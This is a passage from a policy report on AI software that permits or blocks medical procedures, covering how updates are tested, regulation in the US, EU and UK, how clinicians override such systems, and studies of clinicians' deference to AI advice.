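An update can introduce errors that earlier tests could not have found, so the count of error-free cases starts again. Repeating every stage after each small change would be impractical.

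Reviewers can check an update with less work by running the old and new versions on the same recent cases and reviewing only those where the decisions differ. If an update changes 40 decisions out of 10,000, clinicians can examine all 40 within days. If it changes none out of 3,000, it probably affects fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases, by the rule of three. This comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the random reviews have to continue.

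If the system uses a language model, the team should run each case several times, since the verdict on the same case can vary even without an update. The hospital also needs a contract that bars the supplier from changing the model without notice. After a major change, such as a new model or a new type of procedure, the system should go back through shadow mode.

### The safety case

Engineers bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) distinguishes claims about the product, such as that it is free of a certain hazard, from claims about the process, such as that the developers followed a standard, and claims about whether the argument itself deserves confidence.

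A process claim is much easier to support, but a team can follow every step of a standard and still enforce a bad medical rule. A safety case for a gate should therefore rest mainly on claims about what it does to patients, such as these:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The gate reads the right patient's record | Test records with shared names and split histories | Combinations that nobody tested |
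| It misses fewer than 1 in 100 unsuitable patients | 300 unsuitable patients in shadow mode and no misses | How anyone knew that they were unsuitable |
| A wrongly blocked urgent patient gets treated in time | Timed drills, including at night | Staff who expect the drill |
| The laser and ventilator stay in a safe order if the network fails | A mathematical proof of the timers | The medical numbers in the proof |

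Some British hospitals already prepare safety cases for AI. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that ran its software in shadow mode and used the findings to prepare a safety case under DCB0160, an NHS standard for introducing health software.

A safety case can accept some remaining risk. Gleirscher and Kugele explain that regulations in countries such as Britain and Australia treat a system as safe once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a gate, that cost includes false blocks. A hospital could nearly always prevent a few more false permits by lowering the blocking threshold, but the gate would then block more suitable patients.

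## What would regulators require?

Whether a company must show a regulator its test results before selling a system that permits or blocks procedures depends mostly on whether the law treats the system as a medical device. American law exempts some software that only advises clinicians from being classed as a device, and European law exempts much less. In both places, software that switches a surgical laser on and off is almost certainly a device, while software that decides whether an insurer will pay for the same treatment usually is not.

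### Four conditions for an American exemption

In 2016 Congress excluded decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, but only if the software meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets these conditions with dozens of examples. The table applies the conditions to two products for varicose veins.

| Condition | Software that only advises | Gate that controls the laser |
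|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or signals | Meets it if the software takes the reflux time from a written report | The same, but fails if the gate also uses a live oxygen reading |
| Works from medical information | Meets it with records, guidelines and published studies | Meets it with the same sources |
| Supports or recommends, without directing the clinician | Meets it | Fails |
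| Lets the clinician check the basis for the recommendation | Meets it if the software shows its sources and any missing facts | Probably fails if the verdict arrives with the patient on the table |

Whether software meets the first condition depends on small design choices. A reflux time in a doctor's report is medical information, but software that measured the reflux from the ultrasound images would be a device. The FDA does not count biometric identity checks, such as a retinal scan at the door of a secure building, as devices, so the iris check in Homer's patent might not count either if it only identified the patient.

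The gate clearly fails the third condition. The FDA distinguishes a specific treatment directive from a recommendation, and software that disables a laser gives the clinician no recommendation to consider.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single answer. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. In one of its examples, which resembles an advisory version of the gate, software assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon, and a clinician reviews the suggestion before acting on it. The policy would not cover the same software for back pain after an accident, when the patient may need immediate treatment. It would also not cover a gate, because a gate acts on its own answer.

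Hard stops in hospital records are harder to classify. The FDA's list of exempt software includes warnings about drug interactions and duplicate tests, but the software in its examples notifies clinicians or advises them to cancel an order. The Philadelphia warfarin block used the same kind of information and stopped the order. That looks like a directive under the FDA's reasoning, though none of its examples covers an alert that the clinician cannot dismiss. Some hospitals may therefore be using blocks that legally count as devices but that no one has reviewed as devices.

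The FDA recommends that a company meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how it developed and tested the software, and by having the software show which facts about the patient it used. One of the agency's examples is software that ranks treatments for depression using clinical studies. It counts as a device because it neither provides the full studies nor identifies those that best match the patient. The FDA also considers clinicians unlikely to have time to check the basis of an urgent recommendation, and notes that automation bias increases under pressure.

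The FDA's interpretation is not binding, and it can change quickly. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute. The agency replaced it on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA changed the guidance so substantially without asking for public comment. A product that depends on the new leeway is still legally a device, so a later FDA could enforce the rules against it.

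### Software that controls a laser

The FDA pays particular attention to software that controls another device's operation, function or energy source, such as programs that change an infusion pump's settings or remotely control an X-ray machine. Its description refers to implanted or worn devices, although an X-ray machine is neither. Software that enables a surgical laser's beam fits the category well, though surgical lasers are not among the FDA's examples. The exemption for recommendations would not apply, because a signal to a laser is not advice to a clinician.

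A company might try to avoid a full review by splitting the product into one program that reads the patient's record and makes a recommendation, and another that locks the laser. The FDA allows products to combine exempt functions with device functions. But the first program's output would control the lock, so the agency could hardly judge whether the lock was safe without testing that output too.

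### Routes to the American market

The FDA has three main routes for authorizing medical devices. Under the 510(k) route, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the riskiest devices.

Surgical lasers usually take the 510(k) route. A company could present its gate as a feature of the laser, but it would struggle to find an existing product that decides from a patient's record whether the laser may fire. De Novo therefore seems the most likely route for the first gate, unless the FDA concluded that a wrong decision could kill a patient, in which case it could require premarket approval. If the gate worked with several manufacturers' lasers, the FDA could classify it separately from them. The FDA's *Medical Device Accessories*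 (2017) describes this option for accessories that serve more than one parent device.

The FDA's first decision would affect later products, because once one gate had De Novo authorisation, competitors could use the 510(k) route by comparing theirs with it. If the FDA accepted the first gate without a trial in patients, it would find it harder to require a trial for later ones. That would be a poor precedent, because Lee and colleagues found much higher odds of recall among AI devices with no reported clinical validation.

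### Updating the model without a new application

A change to an authorised device can require a new application, which is impractical for a company that wants to retrain its software several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. The FDA set out its final recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that companies can use a plan with any of the three authorisation routes, and that some changes still need a new application.

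*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists three parts of a plan: the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The company behind a vein gate might plan to retrain its model on notes from new hospitals. To test the new version, it could compare the two versions' decisions on recent cases and keep the old one if the new one approved more unsuitable patients. The impact assessment would cover what happens to patients if the retrained model misreads their notes. Extending the gate to torn retinas would need a new application, since it would change what the device is for.

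Changes to medical rules are harder for a company to include in its plan. When reviewers stopped recommending a six-month wait between isotretinoin and some laser treatments, a system that blocked these treatments during the wait would have had to start permitting them. The company could not have listed that change in advance because nobody knew what the evidence would show. It could have described how it would assess any new guideline, but it is uncertain how much freedom the FDA would allow on that basis.

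If a company builds its gate on another firm's language model, any change the supplier makes without notice would also fall outside the plan.

### How Europe would classify the gate

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The software is not exempt just because a doctor can check its advice. Devices in class IIa or above need review by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. An advisory program for varicose veins would therefore generally need review in the EU even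 if it needs none in the United States.

Because the gate controls the laser, it also falls under a separate rule, which puts software that drives a device or influences its use in the same class as that device. Surgical lasers are generally class IIb, so the gate would be at least IIb. Where several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class. A gate for torn retinas could be in class III, above the laser it controls, because a false block could cause a patient to lose their sight.

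### When the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the product. A class IIb gate meets both conditions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the definition of a safety component to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It leaves out AI that serves only efficiency or convenience. A laser maker probably couldn't avoid this definition by describing a built-in gate as a tool for enforcing insurers' rules if the gate also checked whether the treatment was safe for the patient. A gate sold as a medical device in its own right would be high-risk anyway.

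The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* places medical devices in the second group, so the duties apply to the gate from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

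A system already on the market when the duties begin in August 2028 can benefit from a grace period until its design changes significantly. This unintentionally gives companies a reason to launch before that date and then avoid major improvements.

### Two European laws, or one?

AI-based medical devices currently have to satisfy both EU medical device law and the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that a group of governments led by Germany wanted AI in regulated products to be covered only by the law for each product. The Omnibus made that change for machinery but not for medical devices. It does let the European Commission waive particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

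In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed reforms to the Medical Device Regulation that would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's list of product laws where AI requirements apply only through the sector's own rules. The proposal would also lower the risk class of some software, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). That could matter a great deal for advisory programs, because a class I product generally needs no outside review and so would not be high-risk by this route. A gate that took its class from a surgical laser would be less likely to benefit.

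German industry has pressed for simpler rules. DIHK (2026), the national association of chambers of commerce, complains that the AI Act and device law overlap for software. Several testing organisations disagree. In an open letter reported by ZWP online, they warn that the reforms would sharply reduce the safety of devices and insist that the AI Act must keep applying to them. These organisations are not neutral, since they earn their income from assessing products and their letter mentions the economic cost to notified bodies. They were still warning against the reform in late September 2026, when EU health ministers met to discuss it (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)).

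If the reform passes unchanged, an AI system that permits or blocks procedures will still need approval as a medical device. Rules that have not yet been written would determine whether it must also keep the logs and provide the human oversight that the AI Act describes.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain classifies medical software under regulations from 2002, which follow an older EU directive. Software that drives a device takes that device's class, so a gate on a surgical laser would need an outside assessment there too. Much advisory software falls into class I, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance. In 2022 the government announced plans to put riskier software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

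### The insurer's tool

Suppose a company sells the same software to a laser manufacturer and to an insurer, and both use it to decide whether patients' records meet the same criteria for a procedure. The manufacturer would need the FDA's permission to sell its laser with the software. The insurer could probably use it without any device review, even though a refusal in either case would stop a patient who cannot pay for the procedure from having it.

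The difference comes from the intended use. American device law covers products meant for diagnosing or treating disease, while an insurer's tool is meant for deciding what to pay. Congress also excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including the "determination of health benefit eligibility", as the FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* sets out. Neither insurers nor the companies in the WISeR pilot are health care facilities, so it is debatable whether the exclusion covers them. This has seldom mattered in practice, because the FDA has generally not treated such administrative functions as devices, as eHealth Initiative's *FDA Continues Implementation of 21st Century Cures Health IT Software Provisions* notes.

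Europe has the same gap in device law, but the AI Act partly fills it. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes AI that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to judge whether people are eligible for essential services such as health care. A European version of WISeR would therefore probably have to meet the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027, eight months before a gate on a laser would. The only other health insurance uses on the list are assessing risk and setting prices, so a private insurer's approval tool may not be covered.

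### Should the gap close?

The main reason to close this gap is its effect on patients. Use of the covered procedures fell soon after WISeR began, and few medical devices change care on that scale without someone first having to prove that they work. A review before launch might also have held back the unfinished software in Ohio. Device manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but no one has to file such a report when a patient deteriorates after a wrong refusal.

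Device law would still be an awkward way to regulate coverage decisions. Insurers refused procedures long before they used AI, and a human reviewer with a checklist can apply the same rule to the same record. If only the software needed approval, an insurer could go back to human reviewers and refuse just as many patients. The FDA would also test whether the software applied a coverage rule correctly without judging the rule itself. Many of WISeR's worst failures were unsent letters and unanswered requests, which a review of the software's accuracy would have missed.

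Those who oppose closing the gap can also point out that a surgeon may still legally operate after a refusal to pay. But most patients could not afford surgery without coverage, so the argument is stronger for a cheap injection than for an implanted nerve stimulator.

The insurer's own regulator, CMS, seems better placed to act. Before a company handled live requests, CMS could require it to test its software on several thousand past requests that independent clinicians had already judged. The company would then have to publish how often the software wrongly refused or approved a request. CMS could also count patients who were harmed while waiting. Neither step requires a new definition of a medical device, and both would apply equally to human reviewers.

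In the meantime, the FDA can collect evidence for the report it must produce every two years on the risks and benefits of the software that Congress excluded. In July 2026 it asked for comments on patient safety for the next report, including how staff escalate problems and whether they rely too heavily on the software, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026). The government can bring exempt decision support software back under device law if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. That power does not appear to extend to administrative software, so if the exclusion does cover insurers' tools, only Congress could end the exclusion.

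## Who may override the gate, and how?

Some of the gate's verdicts will be wrong, so someone needs the authority to override them. An override is an authorised human decision to act against a verdict. A surgeon might want to treat a patient whom the gate has blocked, or not to treat one whom it has cleared.

Proceeding despite a block is usually riskier than declining a cleared procedure. The surgeon can't undo the operation if the block was correct, but a team that declines can usually reconsider the next day. It therefore makes sense to require more people's agreement to proceed than to decline. The table shows one reasonable division of authority.

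| | Proceed despite a block | Decline despite a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Alone in an emergency, otherwise with a colleague's agreement | Yes, alone |
| Second clinician | Approves or rejects the request | Can object, and the team should pause |
| Hospital | Sets the override rules and names who may use them | Yes, for example if it lacks trained staff |
| Payer | Can agree to pay, but should not control the device | Can refuse to pay, but not forbid the treatment |
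| Manufacturer | Can release a faulty lock, but should not judge the patient | Can withdraw an unsafe laser |
| Patient | Can ask for a review, but usually can't compel treatment | Yes, at any time |

A permit should mean only that the procedure may go ahead. If surgeons had to justify every cleared operation they decided against, that requirement would push them towards operating. A surgeon who finds an infected leg on the morning of a vein ablation should be able to cancel without entering a reason in the software.

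A competent adult can refuse treatment even if the surgeon recommends it and the gate permits it. But a patient usually can't make a surgeon perform an operation the surgeon thinks is wrong. A patient whose procedure is wrongly blocked must therefore find a clinician who will contest the block, which is a good reason to let patients request a review themselves.

Hospitals can also make a rule stricter than it needs to be without anyone noticing. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* reports an interview with a prescriber who believed that the limit for acute pain was three days' supply, because the hospital's software entered three days by default. During the interview, the prescriber learned that the law allowed five. A gate should show who set each rule, so that clinicians know whom to ask for an exception.

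The manufacturer should have only a small role in overrides. If only the manufacturer could release a lock on the laser, a surgeon treating a patient at night would depend on the company's support line.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system safely. The hospital chooses those people, who need the training and authority to do the job.

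Stopping the gate would not help a blocked patient, because the laser would stay off. The power to reverse the gate's decision is more useful, and an AI gate whose blocks nobody could lift would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. But the article sets no deadline for an override, so a hospital might comply even if its override process took a week.

American states have focused their rules on insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI to review requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed their own restrictions in 2025. The American Medical Association has called for a person to examine the patient's record before an insurer refuses care.

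California's law gives the decision to a clinician, but that clinician works for the insurer and may never have met the patient. The treating surgeon can't overrule a refusal, and the law doesn't cover a hospital that uses the same software to lock its own laser.

### Five designs

Hospitals could allow overrides in several ways, or not at all. The delays in the table are rough estimates for a hospital with staff on call.

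| Design | Likely delay | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override with a stated reason | Under a minute | Low-risk procedures | Clinicians may type anything |
| Second signature | Minutes to hours | Planned procedures with lasting effects | Someone has to be available |
| Emergency access with later review | Seconds | Patients whom a delay could harm | It can become routine |
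| Appeal to an independent reviewer | Days | Disputed planned procedures | Too slow for urgent cases |
| No override | Does not apply | Dangers that a device can measure and that have no exceptions | A faulty sensor can stop treatment |

Suppose the gate blocks a vein ablation because the patient has not worn compression stockings for three months, and the surgeon objects that specialist guidelines advise against this requirement. Because the laser will permanently close the vein, a second specialist's signature seems worth the wait, even though a typed reason would be quicker. The hospital should choose that specialist, since the surgeon could otherwise pick an agreeable colleague. If the two disagree, an independent reviewer can take a week to decide without much risk to the patient.

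When a patient with a torn retina arrives on a Saturday night, the gate might return "evidence insufficient" because another clinic has not sent its records. The patient can't wait for those records, so the surgeon should be able to confirm the patient's identity, select emergency access and start laser treatment. Another eye surgeon would review the case the next day, checking whether the patient needed the treatment and why the gate could not give an answer.

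Second signatures would take a manageable amount of time in most hospitals. In the earlier example, the gate blocked 670 of 10,000 planned procedures. If surgeons contested every block and each review took ten minutes, specialists would spend about 112 hours on the reviews.

A hospital should allow no override of blocks that prevent a few physical dangers. During airway surgery, for example, the surgeon should not be able to bypass the rule that the ventilator pauses before the laser fires. Judgements about whether a patient should have an operation nearly always have exceptions, so blocks based on them need an override.

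### What override rates show

The best evidence on how clinicians use overrides comes from drug alerts. Clinicians can dismiss most of these alerts without anyone else's approval, so the results may not apply to a laser that an AI system has locked.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In the studies where reviewers such as pharmacists and physicians assessed the overrides, the overall share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

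The share of overrides that reviewers approved of varied greatly by type of alert: 83 to 100% for allergy alerts, 0 to 84% for drug interaction alerts and 12 to 88% for alerts about the kidneys. These ranges come from the individual studies listed in Poly and colleagues' review and do not fully match its abstract.

Two of the studies show why an override rate means little by itself. In a study of hospital patients, prescribers overrode 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 84.5% of those overrides appropriate. Prescribers were therefore right to dismiss about 81 of every 100 alerts, which suggests the hospital needed better alerts. In a study of kidney alerts for outpatients, doctors overrode 78.2%, but reviewers judged only 29.4% of those overrides appropriate. These doctors wrongly dismissed about 55 of every 100 alerts, so they needed to pay more attention to them.

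Even a surgeon who never made a mistake could have a high override rate. Of the 670 blocks in the earlier example, 490 were wrong, so that surgeon would override 73% of them. An administrator who took that rate as a sign of disobedience and restricted overrides would harm patients. A low rate can also be a bad sign, because the override may be too slow or surgeons may be afraid to use it.

The reviewers often counted an override as appropriate if the doctor's stated reason was acceptable. One of the most common reasons was "will monitor", but Poly and colleagues note that nothing confirmed that the doctors did. In one case, a doctor overrode an allergy alert for the antibiotic vancomycin on the grounds that the patient had taken it before without a reaction, and the patient developed a rash.

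Inappropriate overrides seem more dangerous than appropriate ones. One intensive care study in the review found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. This comparison doesn't show what would have happened if clinicians had obeyed every alert, because some clinicians would then have withheld drugs that patients needed.

The evidence does not support Poly and colleagues' general recommendation of hard stops for alerts about drug interactions, the kidneys and older patients. They recommend hard stops because reviewers so often disagreed with overrides of these alerts. But in one of their studies, reviewers approved of 84% of the overrides for drug interactions, so a hard stop there would mostly have blocked justified prescriptions. The Philadelphia warfarin block, also a hard stop on a drug interaction, delayed treatment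 that patients needed.

Later figures vary as widely. Prescribers at the Alabama hospital overrode nearly 99% of allergy alerts in 2023. Doctors in a South Korean emergency department overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts in 2016 and 2017, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020). Those alerts appeared inside the order form and did not interrupt the doctor, which may help explain the lower rate.

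Doctors in the study overrode fewer alerts for the most severely ill patients (57%) than for the least severely ill (69%). Junior doctors overrode slightly more alerts than senior ones. The study didn't assess whether the overrides were appropriate, so it can't show who made better decisions.

### Forgetting to override

An override can fail because a busy doctor forgets to use it. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed doctors and nurses on three heart wards at a London hospital. One alert prompted prescribers to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. It appeared for every medicine and blocked the prescription until the prescriber either completed the assessment or overrode the alert and gave a reason.

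Prescribers overrode this alert 14 out of 15 times during ward rounds, but only 6 out of 19 times outside them. Junior doctors typed in prescriptions while the round moved from bed to bed and usually did the assessments in the afternoon, so the difference had little to do with whether they agreed with the alert.

In interviews, staff described urgent medicines being delayed and prescriptions never going through because nobody had pressed the override button. One doctor learned that a patient's potassium was missing only when a colleague asked about it. The study was small, and the interviews can't show how often this happened. Prescribers overrode 77 of 119 alerts across all types (65%), although the paper's abstract gives 69% of 199.

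Senior doctors on these rounds made the decisions but didn't enter the prescriptions, so they could easily have been unaware of the alerts. If a gate notified only the person entering the order, the surgeon might not learn about a block until the patient arrived for treatment. The gate should notify the surgeon directly and keep the case on a list of unresolved blocks until someone overrides the block, cancels the procedure or sends the case for review.

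### The Vanderbilt case

In December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center died after a nurse used an override to take the wrong drug from a computerised medication cabinet. These cabinets normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the order. The override lets nurses skip the check when a delay could harm the patient.

Charlene Murphey, 75, had been admitted with bleeding in the brain and was improving. She was claustrophobic, so her doctor ordered a sedative, Versed, for a scan. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' inspection report, *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), gives the times. Staff entered the order at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49. At 2:59 the nurse, RaDonda Vaught, used the override and instead took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Staff called an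 emergency team at 3:29, and Murphey died the next day.

KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Vaught typed "VE" for Versed, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When she found nothing, she triggered the override, which gave her access to many more drugs. She typed "VE" again, and this time vecuronium came up. A case summary from the University of Florida (2022) adds that the order had not appeared when she entered the patient's name.

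The pharmacist had approved the correct drug ten minutes earlier, so Vaught did not need to skip the check to save time. The override also gave her access to a dangerous drug that nobody had ordered for Murphey.

A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders, but nurses often used them. Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses needed an override even to get a bag of fluids. At her trial, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution testified that all the hospital's nurses faced delays at the cabinets in late 2017. A nurse educator also said that overrides were common, according to Advisory Board (2022).

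Nurses had used overrides for Murphey almost two dozen times in the days before her death, according to *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which strongly opposed the prosecution. *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*, in Becker's Hospital Review, attributes a similar figure, at least 20 in three days, to Vaught, so the two reports may not be independent.

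In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, but acquitted her of reckless homicide. She received three years' probation. Prosecutors had described the override as reckless. Vaught also failed to check the name on the vial and left Murphey unmonitored after the injection. A state investigator testified that health officials believed the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility".

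Routine overrides are dangerous partly because they rarely cause harm, so a nurse who has safely overridden the medication cabinet hundreds of times has little reason to treat the next warning differently. Of the 583 medication errors involving overrides that Pennsylvania hospitals reported in 2013 and 2014, only two harmed a patient.

### Keeping overrides narrow and rare

After Murphey's death, Vanderbilt removed the paralysing drug vecuronium from its override list in March 2018. It left rocuronium, a similar drug, on the list because doctors might need it immediately in an emergency. The hospital later changed the search so that nurses had to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find any paralysing drug by override.

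Some hospitals also make nurses type more of a drug's name to find it in a medication cabinet, and ISMP reports that at least one cabinet maker had added a five-letter option by 2020. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, cites a recommendation to combine longer entries with closer scrutiny of overrides. But a stricter search can cause delays, and *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* warns that a nurse who misspells a name may fail to find an emergency drug.

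An override on a surgical laser should be as narrow as possible. If a surgeon overrides a block on treating one patient's left leg, the laser should unlock for that patient, that treatment and that session. The identity check and the limits on the laser's power should stay in place, because the surgeon has disputed only whether the patient should have the treatment.

The hospital should also count overrides for each rule and investigate any rule that surgeons override every day. The rule may be wrong, or the gate may be receiving records too late. At Vanderbilt, around 20 overrides for one patient in three days should have prompted someone to find out why nurses couldn't get her medicines in the normal way.

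## Do clinicians catch the system's mistakes?

Clinicians catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but in experiments they also accept wrong answers they would have avoided on their own. The right to override the system protects a patient only if someone notices that its decision is wrong.

Suppose the gate permits laser ablation of a healthy vein because it checked only how long the reflux lasted. To catch the mistake, the surgeon needs time to read the ultrasound report, which has to show where the reflux was. The surgeon also has to know that reflux at the groin alone doesn't justify the treatment, and must be free to cancel. Even then, the surgeon needs a reason to look, and someone who proposed the operation and may earn a fee for it has little incentive to question the gate's approval.

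### When a language model is wrong

Researchers in Pakistan tested 44 physicians under fairly favourable conditions in the 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could ignore ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half saw its normal suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

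The physicians with normal suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among physicians who read the errors. Every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

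Trials with an error in every second case measure how clinicians respond to a mistake, but the total harm also depends on how often the system makes one, and a hospital would tolerate far fewer errors than that. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists used an AI model whose errors all occurred naturally. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of these, or about a tenth, pathologists did worse because they adopted the model's wrong answer.

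### Does experience protect clinicians?

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in about half the readings. Residents then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

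In an older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 real mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
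|---|---|---|
| Junior residents, 2026 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Senior residents, 2026 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, 2023 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, 2023 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, 2023 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in both studies, but the senior residents had an easier task. Their cases described the findings in words, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a trained reader could see the contradiction. The radiologists in the 2023 study had to interpret images, and the system had just been right ten times in a row. Clinicians could come to trust a system that permits or blocks procedures in the same way if it performed well in its first month.

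Warning clinicians doesn't solve the problem either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

### Explanations and citations

Regulators often treat explanations as a safeguard, assuming that clinicians who see the system's reasoning will notice when it is bad. A randomised study in *JAMA* tested this on 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 points with a good model and its explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss only slightly, to 9.1 points, according to *Beyond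 Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that these explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the explanation had good grounds to reject the diagnosis. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice but doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

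Citing sources may make a system safer because clinicians can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers, judged whether the cited sources supported them, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

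The assistant could mislead physicians in the 48 decisions where they were right at first and it was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they saw no support for the assistant's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it. That gap is too large to be chance alone, but the study didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and physicians already inclined to change their minds may have read the sources more generously.

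A surgeon can check a quotation from the patient's record in seconds, but checking a research citation means reading the paper and deciding whether it applies to the patient. People defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Listing papers under a gate's verdict could therefore make a wrong verdict more persuasive.

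### Rejecting correct advice

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also sometimes failed to adopt the assistant's correct answer. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the assistant was right, and in 61 of these the physician still did not end up with the right answer. Physicians gave up a correct answer for the assistant's wrong one less often, in 17 decisions.

The study's figures imply that the assistant alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians were right in 82.6% when they used their judgement, so they would have done better by accepting every answer.

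*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians made little use of a language model that outperformed them. The 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

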